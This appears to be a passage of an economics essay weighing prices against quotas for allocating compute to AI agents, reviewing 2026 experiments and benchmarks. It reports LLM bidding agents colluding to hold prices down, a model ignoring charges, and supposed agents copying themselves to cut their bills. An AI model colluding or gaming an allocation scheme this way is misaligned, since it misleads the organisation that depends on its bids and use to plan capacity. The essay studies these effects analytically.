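In 1974, Weitzman defended single prices and quantities as "simple messages, easily comprehended, traditionally employed, and frequently contrasted". Kaplow and Shavell quote this defence and consider it a casual justification for an assumption that decides the result. Weitzman's 1978 paper suggests that he didn't rule out schedules either.

Weitzman's view has some support in practice. Kennedy and colleagues write that regulators rarely use the elaborate pricing schemes economists have proposed. This may be because firms couldn't follow them, but politics could also be the reason. Accenture's rule has only two steps, yet staff were trying to move between plans within two weeks of its start.

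Zi Yang Kang's *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation* (2026) offers a different defence of simple rules. Kang describes Weitzman's approach as one for regulators with rich information and few instruments, and studies regulators with little information and many instruments. The regulator in Kang's model can use any price schedule and knows the average harm per unit of consumption, but not whether heavy users do more harm per unit than light ones. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. For a harmful good, that policy is a ceiling on consumption with no extra tax below it.

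The reason is that heavy users might be doing all the harm. Suppose that half of a company's units have high needs and half have low needs. The company charges them the rental cost of 20 per block, and each block also delays other work, at an average cost of 2. At a price of 20, high-need units use 13 blocks each and low-need units use 7. Kang's rule would add a ceiling of 11 blocks per unit. The company could instead raise the price to 22, and the units would use 12 and 6 blocks. If the high-need units cause all the delay, the average cost of delay and lost work is 24 with the ceiling and 25 with the higher price. If every block causes the same delay, the average cost is 20 with the ceiling and 19 with the higher price.

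So the ceiling is best for an allocator that mainly wants to avoid the worst case, perhaps because a few heavy jobs could delay a training run. Units still pay the rental cost of everything they use, so the ceiling isn't a free allowance. Kang also finds that a flat tax equal to the average harm is best if the regulator knows that light users do more harm per unit.

### When the units are software

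A program can read a complicated message with almost no effort. An agent can look up the price of its next block before every job, and the allocator can send it a new schedule each minute. Fortune (2026) reports that one of Accenture's internal platforms handles about 8.7 trillion tokens a week, and that the firm has built a program called AI Token Navigator to route workloads. A routing program like this could quote a price with every request.

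Kaplow and Shavell also suggest a method that would be tedious for people but that programs could use. Each unit sends the allocator a list of how much compute it would use at each price. The allocator adds up the lists, finds the price at which total demand meets the supply cost, and tells each unit its amount and its bill before anyone starts work. Kaplow and Shavell say this works almost perfectly with many firms. With AI units, it also depends on whether they can accurately estimate the value of their work, and the models Bai and colleagues tested couldn't even predict their own token use well.

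Under a posted price, an agent only has to judge whether the next job is worth the charge. Under a rising schedule, it also has to consider how that job raises the price of everything its unit runs later that week. If several agents in a unit choose their own jobs, each may ignore the cost it adds to the others' work.

A program can also copy itself, which is a problem Weitzman had no reason to consider. Under the schedule 10 + x, a unit that uses 12 blocks pays 192. If it splits into two copies that use six blocks each, they pay 78 each, or 156 together, and their next block costs 16 instead of 22. Together they will therefore use more, 14.4 blocks in a high-need week and 9.6 in a low-need week. The average loss is then 6.24, slightly worse than under a plain quota. Free allowances would also encourage copying, since every new copy would bring its own free blocks, and a refund would even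 pay for copies that do nothing. Accenture doesn't have this problem with its employees, but an allocator of compute to AI agents would have to tie the schedule or allowance to something they can't copy, such as an approved project.

An AI agent gains nothing by splitting into copies under a posted price, because two copies pay the same per block as one. For AI agents, this may be a better argument for simple prices than the difficulty of understanding a complicated price schedule.

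Like a posted price, an allowance with a charge above it fails if the unit ignores money. With ten free blocks and a charge of 22, such a unit takes 23 blocks in a high-need week and 17 in a low-need week, and the average loss is 151.5. The allocator can limit this loss with a hard ceiling well above the free allowance. In the examples above, a ceiling of 14 blocks would never restrict a unit that responds to the refund scheme or the full schedule, even if the unit has the hoarding motive. For a unit that ignores charges, the ceiling would cut the average loss to 30.

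## Experiments with AI agents that bid, pay or hold quotas

An allocator needs a hard ceiling only if some units might ignore charges. Weitzman assumes that every unit responds to them, buying until one more block is worth exactly its price. Several experiments from 2026 bear on whether AI agents respond this way, though most involved bids in a game, radio spectrum or places on a server rather than chip-hours.

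### A charge that one model sometimes ignored

The most direct test comes from *AllocBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents decide whether to build a tool. It raised the visible charge for building and ran Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with 24 random seeds. When the model only had to make the decision, it built less as the charge rose. When it also had to write the tool's code, it kept building at about the same rate, even at charges where the best policy was to build almost nothing.

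With no charge, the two versions fell short of the best choice in hindsight by 4.4 and 4.9. At a charge of 24, the version that wrote code fell short by 68.6, and the other, which responded to the charge, by 61.8. Responding therefore reduced the shortfall by only about a tenth.

Let f be the fraction of each charge that a unit takes into account. For Haiku, f was close to zero when it wrote code and clearly higher when it didn't. An allocator that measured f on one kind of task and raised its price to match would have the wrong price for the other kind. This result comes from one small model on one benchmark, and larger models may do better. But many of the agents that companies now pay for spend their time writing code, where the charge had no effect.

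### How the Kelly mechanism works

When agents bid for compute, each also has to consider how its own bid affects the price. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* with the Kelly mechanism, which Frank Kelly proposed in 1997 for communication networks. Each bidder offers money and receives a share of a fixed supply in proportion to its bid. If two bidders offer 30 and 10 for 100 blocks, they get 75 and 25 blocks, and both pay 0.40 per block. The allocator doesn't have to estimate anyone's needs or guess a price.

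Let unit i bid yᵢ, let Y be the sum of all bids, and let C be the number of blocks. Unit i gets Cyᵢ/Y blocks at a price of p = Y/C per block. A unit that treats this price as fixed raises its bid until its marginal value equals p. If every unit does so, all units have the same marginal value, and no other division of the blocks would produce more total value.

But a higher bid also raises the price of the blocks that the unit would have received anyway. A unit that takes this into account stops when

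marginal value × (1 − its share of the supply) = p.

An agent with a tenth of the supply stops buying while another block is still worth 1.11 times the price, and an agent with half the supply stops while another block is still worth twice the price.

This does most harm when one large unit competes with many small ones. Treat the whole supply as 1, and suppose that each part of it is worth 1 to the large unit and v to the small ones, with v below 1. The large unit should get everything. The small units hardly affect the price, so they bid it up to v. The large unit then stops where 1 − share = v, which leaves a fraction v of the supply with the small units. The work is worth

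(1 − v) + v × v = 1 − v + v²,

which is lowest at v = ½, where it equals ¾. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that self-interested bidding never produces less than three quarters of the best possible value. Their proof requires that marginal value doesn't rise with use, so it wouldn't cover a training run that is useless below a certain size.

The loss is usually much smaller than a quarter. For example, in the week when eight units have high needs and two have low needs, the Kelly mechanism divides the cluster's 100 blocks so that the busy units get about 11.1 each and the quiet ones 5.7. The ideal allocation is 11.2 and 5.2. The loss is about 0.7, compared with 57.6 under fixed quotas of ten blocks each.

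### What the bidding agents did

Yao and colleagues used Gemini Pro, one of Google's larger models, and ran each agent in a separate session so that no agent could see another's reasoning. In the two-agent game, the whole supply is worth 2 to either agent. If the agents bid the same amount, each gets half, worth 1.

| How both agents bid | Each agent's bid | Price of the whole supply | Each agent's profit |
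|---|---|---|---|
| They take the price as given | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Each makes its best reply to the other | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| They hold their bids down together | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The price equals the marginal value, as in Weitzman's model, only in the first row. When prompted to maximise their profit in the current round, the agents settled on the second row. That is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent can gain by changing its bid while the other's bid stays the same.

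With a different prompt, which covered ten rounds, the agents were told that if everyone lowers their bids by the same factor, the shares stay the same and the cost falls. They were also advised to signal with a low bid and to punish a rival that took advantage. In one run, the bids fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.2, and the lower bidder stayed at 0.1 so that the other might match it. Over successive runs, the agents came close to the highest joint profit.

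Yao and colleagues call this the socially optimal outcome, but they count only the bidders' profits and ignore whoever receives the money. Inside an organisation the bids are internal payments, so all three rows are equally good because the supply is used for work worth 2 in each. The low bids do harm when the allocator uses the price to decide how much capacity to buy. At a price of 0.2, the allocator may refuse to double the supply at a cost of 1, although the agents would gain another 2 in value.

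The prompt nearly gave the agents this strategy, so the experiment doesn't show that they would find it unaided. When told only to maximise profit over many rounds, the agents changed their actions slowly, and their final actions depended on their initial ones. In games with more than two agents, they cooperated when they could see each other's bids, but acted erratically when they saw only the total. A bidder needs to know only the total, so the agents failed to use the price information that a market normally provides. An allocator could hide individual bids to discourage agents from holding the price down, but if the bids then become erratic, the allocator will learn little from them about the agents' needs.

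In a second game, each block is worth 15 to either of two agents, and the price per block equals the total number of blocks they use. They started at 5 blocks each, the Nash equilibrium. One agent cut its use to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75, which maximises their joint profit. Near the end of the game one agent raised its use again, to 4.5 and then to 5.25 in the last round.

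Suppose an organisation ran this game for compute and set the price equal to its marginal supply cost. The ideal total would be 15 blocks, with a gain of 112.5. At the Nash equilibrium, the agents use 10 blocks in total and the gain is 100. If they use 3.75 blocks each, the gain falls to 84.4. A price that follows total use can lead a few large agents to use too little compute, because each can keep the price low by using less.

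Agents used similar amounts when their blocks differed only slightly in value, but switched abruptly to acting in their own interest when the difference was large. Yao and colleagues attribute the similar amounts to a concern for fairness, which appears often in the agents' written reasoning. Such fairness would weaken the main advantage of a price, because an agent with somewhat more valuable work wouldn't take more.

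### Traders compared with a fixed rule

In *BLAST* (Abognah and Basir, 2026), agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash traded rights to use radio spectrum. One seller offered 25 blocks of 10 megahertz to three buyers. In one scenario the buyers valued a megahertz at $10, $15 and $20, and in the other all three valued it at $20. The study also ran every market with simple programs in place of the language models. A program bought at a posted price whenever it needed spectrum and the price was no higher than its valuation, much as Weitzman assumes.

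| Market | Buyers' values | Surplus with language models | Surplus with fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price | Different | $2,775 | $2,800 |
| Posted price | Equal | $4,050 | $3,975 |
| First-price auction (winner pays own bid) | Different | $2,600 | $2,775 |
| First-price auction | Equal | $3,525 | $3,975 |
| Second-price auction (winner pays next-highest bid) | Different | $3,050 | $2,550 |
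| Second-price auction | Equal | $4,050 | $4,275 |

Surplus here is the combined gain of the buyers and the seller. In dollars, it was almost the same for the language models and the rule under a posted price. Abognah and Basir also report surplus as a percentage of a benchmark, and the language models scored lower than the rule at a posted price when buyers differed (53.4 against 57.1 percent). The percentages are harder to compare than the dollar amounts because the benchmark changed from run to run.

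Even this is a weak test of how agents respond to prices. The language-model seller charged an average of $7.50 per megahertz, less than any buyer's valuation, so every buyer gained by buying whatever it needed. A price that low can't direct spectrum to the buyer who values it most. Differences between the two columns may also come from how this seller set its price.

The language models' one clear success was the second-price auction with different buyers. A bidder in such an auction does best to bid exactly what the item is worth to it, and the prompts told the agents to bid close to that. The result shows that the agents could follow good advice, but they might not have found this strategy without it. The study gives a single result for each market, with no estimate of how much results would vary if it were repeated. Its conclusion that language models outperform the rule in key metrics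 fits one line of the table much better than the other five.

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) have a language model do the work and a small separate network decide how much to bid. They cite evidence that language models misjudge both their chances of success and their token costs. In their market, an agent buys a partly finished task from the previous agent, works on it and sells it to the next. Its profit is the selling price minus the purchase price and the cost of its tokens, and whoever completes the task collects a reward. The network learns how to bid from past profits.

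Training of this kind could give an allocator agents that do respond to the cost of compute, but they would still need competition. With only one possible buyer at some step, the price collapses, and agents earlier in the chain can't cover their token costs. If the agents are exact copies, they all bid the same amount in a second-price auction, so the winner pays everything the task is worth to it and makes no profit. Gemp and colleagues argue that nobody would enter such a market. A company could order its own copies to take part, but it couldn't train them on differences in profit, because they would all earn the same. When several different agents competed, Gemp and colleagues report, the agents made profits and solved more tasks than systems with a central controller.

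### How alike agents' choices are

Copies of one model may also make the same choices when they don't bid. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and four rounds to finish it. In each round an agent could send its job to server A or server B, both free to use, or wait. B could finish two jobs a round. A was down for the first two rounds and could then finish six a round, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed A as down.

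The agents first had to discover the new capacity. In a controlled test, a program sent every agent to B for two rounds and then let the remaining 12 choose. With the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules, neither OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna nor Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 tried A in any of 1,152 decisions. Ezaki and colleagues then added 69 words explaining that A might recover. With this explanation and a compact status report, Haiku chose A 1.4 percent of the time and Luna 0.7 percent. A longer report gave the same capacities but dated each server's figure separately and labelled it as delayed. With that report, Haiku chose A 99.3 percent of the time and Luna 58.3 percent. If agents are as sensitive to how a price is displayed, an allocator could change demand substantially without changing the price.

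Next, Ezaki and colleagues showed the agents a record of one successful request to A. Nine agents were left, with one round to go. Together they could finish eight jobs if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. If each agent independently chose A with a probability of about 74 percent, they would finish 7.40 jobs on average. All five models did worse. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent practically every valid request to A and finished 6.00 to 6.04 jobs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent two thirds of its requests to B, the smaller server, and finished 4.88.

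The agents weren't even serving their own interests. If eight others choose A, a ninth agent has a two-in-three chance of succeeding there but is certain to succeed at B. Haiku chose A every time, even when told that nine agents were competing.

To see why the agents chose alike, Ezaki and colleagues put a random number in the prompts without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, while in others each saw a different one. Every number appeared equally often in both arrangements.

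| Model | Jobs finished with no number | With the same number for all nine | With different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol sent about 74 percent of its requests to A in both arrangements. But when the agents in a group all saw the same meaningless number, 17 of the 24 groups sent everything to A and the other seven sent nearly everything to B. The formula for the swing in total use implies that the shared number produced a correlation of about 0.84 between the agents' choices.

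Without any number, Haiku and Sol were unanimous, but an allocator could cope with that more easily because it would know in advance what they would all do. Prices lose some of their advantage when agents change together in ways the allocator doesn't expect. Ezaki and colleagues also found some changes of this kind, which affect every copy of a model at once. Before seeing the record of success, Luna chose A 27 percent of the time in one batch of tests and 52 percent in another, with the same prompts. Haiku's share ranged from 26 to 45 percent.

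The experiment also suggests a limit on what one posted price can do. Identical agents that see the same price and know the same things have the same probability of choosing A, so they can't finish more than 7.40 jobs on average at any price. Assigning places can do better. When a rule used private random numbers to assign each agent a server, Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and finished 7.46 jobs. A program that assigned places one at a time could reach eight. A rule that sent a few agents to B and let the others choose was less reliable. It raised Haiku's result from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of the Luna agents that were free to choose also went to B.

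Crowding did no lasting harm when agents had another round to finish, or when fewer jobs were waiting. Each agent also had only one job, and all the jobs were equally important. In a company, copies with different jobs and records would receive different prompts, and that alone might spread out their choices, as the random numbers did for Sol and Gemini.

### Weighing each token

Two papers from May 2026 argue that agents should apply economic reasoning to compute. Zhu's position paper, *Agentic AI Systems Should Be Designed as Marginal Token Allocators*, proposes that a system spend the next token where it adds the most value after subtracting the costs of computation, delay and possible mistakes. The rule applies to the choice of model, an agent's planning and checking, the machines that produce the tokens, and training.

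In Zhu's example, a cheap model succeeds with probability 0.7 and costs 1, while a better one succeeds with probability 0.9 and costs 5. On a task worth 10, the expected value after subtracting the model's cost is 6 for the cheap model and 4 for the better one. On a task worth 100, it is 69 and 85. The better model is worth its price when the task is worth more than 20. If the cheap model also takes a harmful action 5 percent of the time and the better one 1 percent, and each such action does 50 in damage, the threshold falls to 10. An agent that tried to use as few tokens as possible would pick the wrong model for many tasks, and it might skip the checks that catch its own mistakes.

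Zhu also objects to flat token rates, because a request with a long context delays other people's work more than a short one does. Zhu would charge each request for the delay it causes, which is the marginal supply cost, as a road toll does at rush hour. A perfect price and a perfect quota both satisfy Zhu's rule, so it describes the right amount of compute but not how an allocator should achieve it. Zhu favours prices, arguing that the result is efficient if every part of the system takes the same prices as given, but the agents that Yao and colleagues tested did not take prices as given.

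The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats tokens as an input to production that can partly replace other inputs. A small model that reasons at length may reach the same answer as a large model that reasons briefly. If an allocator caps the number of tokens, an agent therefore has a reason to choose the large model, which uses fewer tokens but costs more per token. Setting the cap in dollars, or charging each model's true cost, avoids this.

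Agents still have to estimate the value of the next token, and they forecast their own token use poorly, which suggests that they often can't do this accurately. Lin and colleagues also found that an agent's first-turn estimate differs from its later ones, so an agent that accepts a job at the posted price may judge halfway through that it should have declined.

*R³-Bench* (2026) tests a related skill by giving models several problems and a single shared budget. The models did worse than their results on single problems would predict, and neither a larger budget nor access to tools reliably closed the gap. Under moderate pressure, splitting the budget equally among the problems beat the benchmark's contest policy for three of six models. A unit that can't rank its own jobs gets less from a given amount of compute under either a price or a quota. It also gains less from the freedom a price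 allows, since the extra blocks it buys in a busy week may go to the wrong jobs.

### A quota that agents cannot exceed

In *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) chose quotas for a large project in which AI agents turned 1,000 research papers into tasks for other agents. The agents reproduced each paper's main result on a shared pool of machines. A program called Nexus controlled how much compute each paper could use, because Lu and colleagues thought an agent "should not be trusted to enforce its own compute budget" just because a prompt tells it to be careful.

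An agent in this system has to request each job through Nexus by writing a short file that lists what to run and on how many chips. Nexus checks the request against the paper's remaining chip-hours and its limits on chips in use at once, machine types and job length. If the request passes, Nexus forwards it to the pool. When the job ends, Nexus frees the chips and deducts the time from the budget. An agent whose budget has run out has to finish with the results it has.

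Nexus also wakes the agent at intervals during a long job and shows it the latest logs. The agent can cancel a job that is clearly failing and save the rest of its budget. If the agent doesn't answer, the job continues. The option to cancel gives a quota some of the benefit of a price, since hours saved on a failed run are available for a better one. But the agent has a reason to save hours only if it expects to need them.

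Most of these agents had no such need. Each paper could use up to 70 chip-hours, but the median paper used 0.4. The 1,000 papers used 2,286 in total, about 3 percent of what the limit allowed. The average was nearly six times the median, so a small number of papers used much of the compute, as a few employees did at companies with spending caps. At these levels of use, the quota mainly guarded against accidents. It wouldn't ration a crowded pool, because thousands of agents could each stay below 70 chip-hours and still form a long queue.

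The agents' low use of compute is only weak evidence that they wouldn't hoard it, because Lu and colleagues had picked papers that needed little compute to reproduce and let the agents shrink the experiments. The agents also couldn't hoard machines, because a Nexus budget only gives permission to run jobs. Unlike production quota in Google's Borg, it doesn't reserve any machines, so unused hours don't leave chips idle.

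Lu and colleagues fixed budgets partly so that they could compare attempts at research, since an agent that could buy more compute might look more skilful than it was. An organisation that uses agents' results to choose which model to buy or which method to adopt has the same reason to hold compute constant, even if charging for compute would get more work done.

### No direct test of a price against a quota

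Searches of research preprints found no experiment that gave the same AI agents compute at a posted price and then under a quota, and none that measured hoarding by AI agents. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them.

*PORA* (2026) has the closest design. It trains a controller to decide how much reasoning an agent should do at each step, using learned prices for capacity, and compares this with giving the agent the same allowance at every step. The comparison covers seven settings, including programming, customer service and mathematics. But only the controller uses the prices, so the study tests whether varying the allowance helps and can't show what an agent would do if it had to pay. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gives the agents themselves priced actions and a stated budget in the same task, and changes the budget to see whether the seven agents tested choose different tools.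 Researchers could adapt it by removing the budget in some runs and the prices in others.

The studies of trading measure hoarding only indirectly. Abognah and Basir tracked how concentrated spectrum ownership became. Ownership was most concentrated in the second-price auction with different buyers, which also produced the highest surplus in that scenario, so a buyer with a large holding may simply have the best use for it.

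A proper test would give agents jobs whose value the experimenter knows. The experimenter could change the price at random to measure how strongly the agents respond. Agents could also reserve chips in advance, with and without news of a coming shortage, to show how much they hold beyond what their jobs justify. Repeating the test with copies of one model and with a mixture of models would show how correlated the agents' errors are in each case. The experiment would cost little compared with the bills that led companies to cap their staff's compute use, and a firm with many agents could run it on its own cluster.
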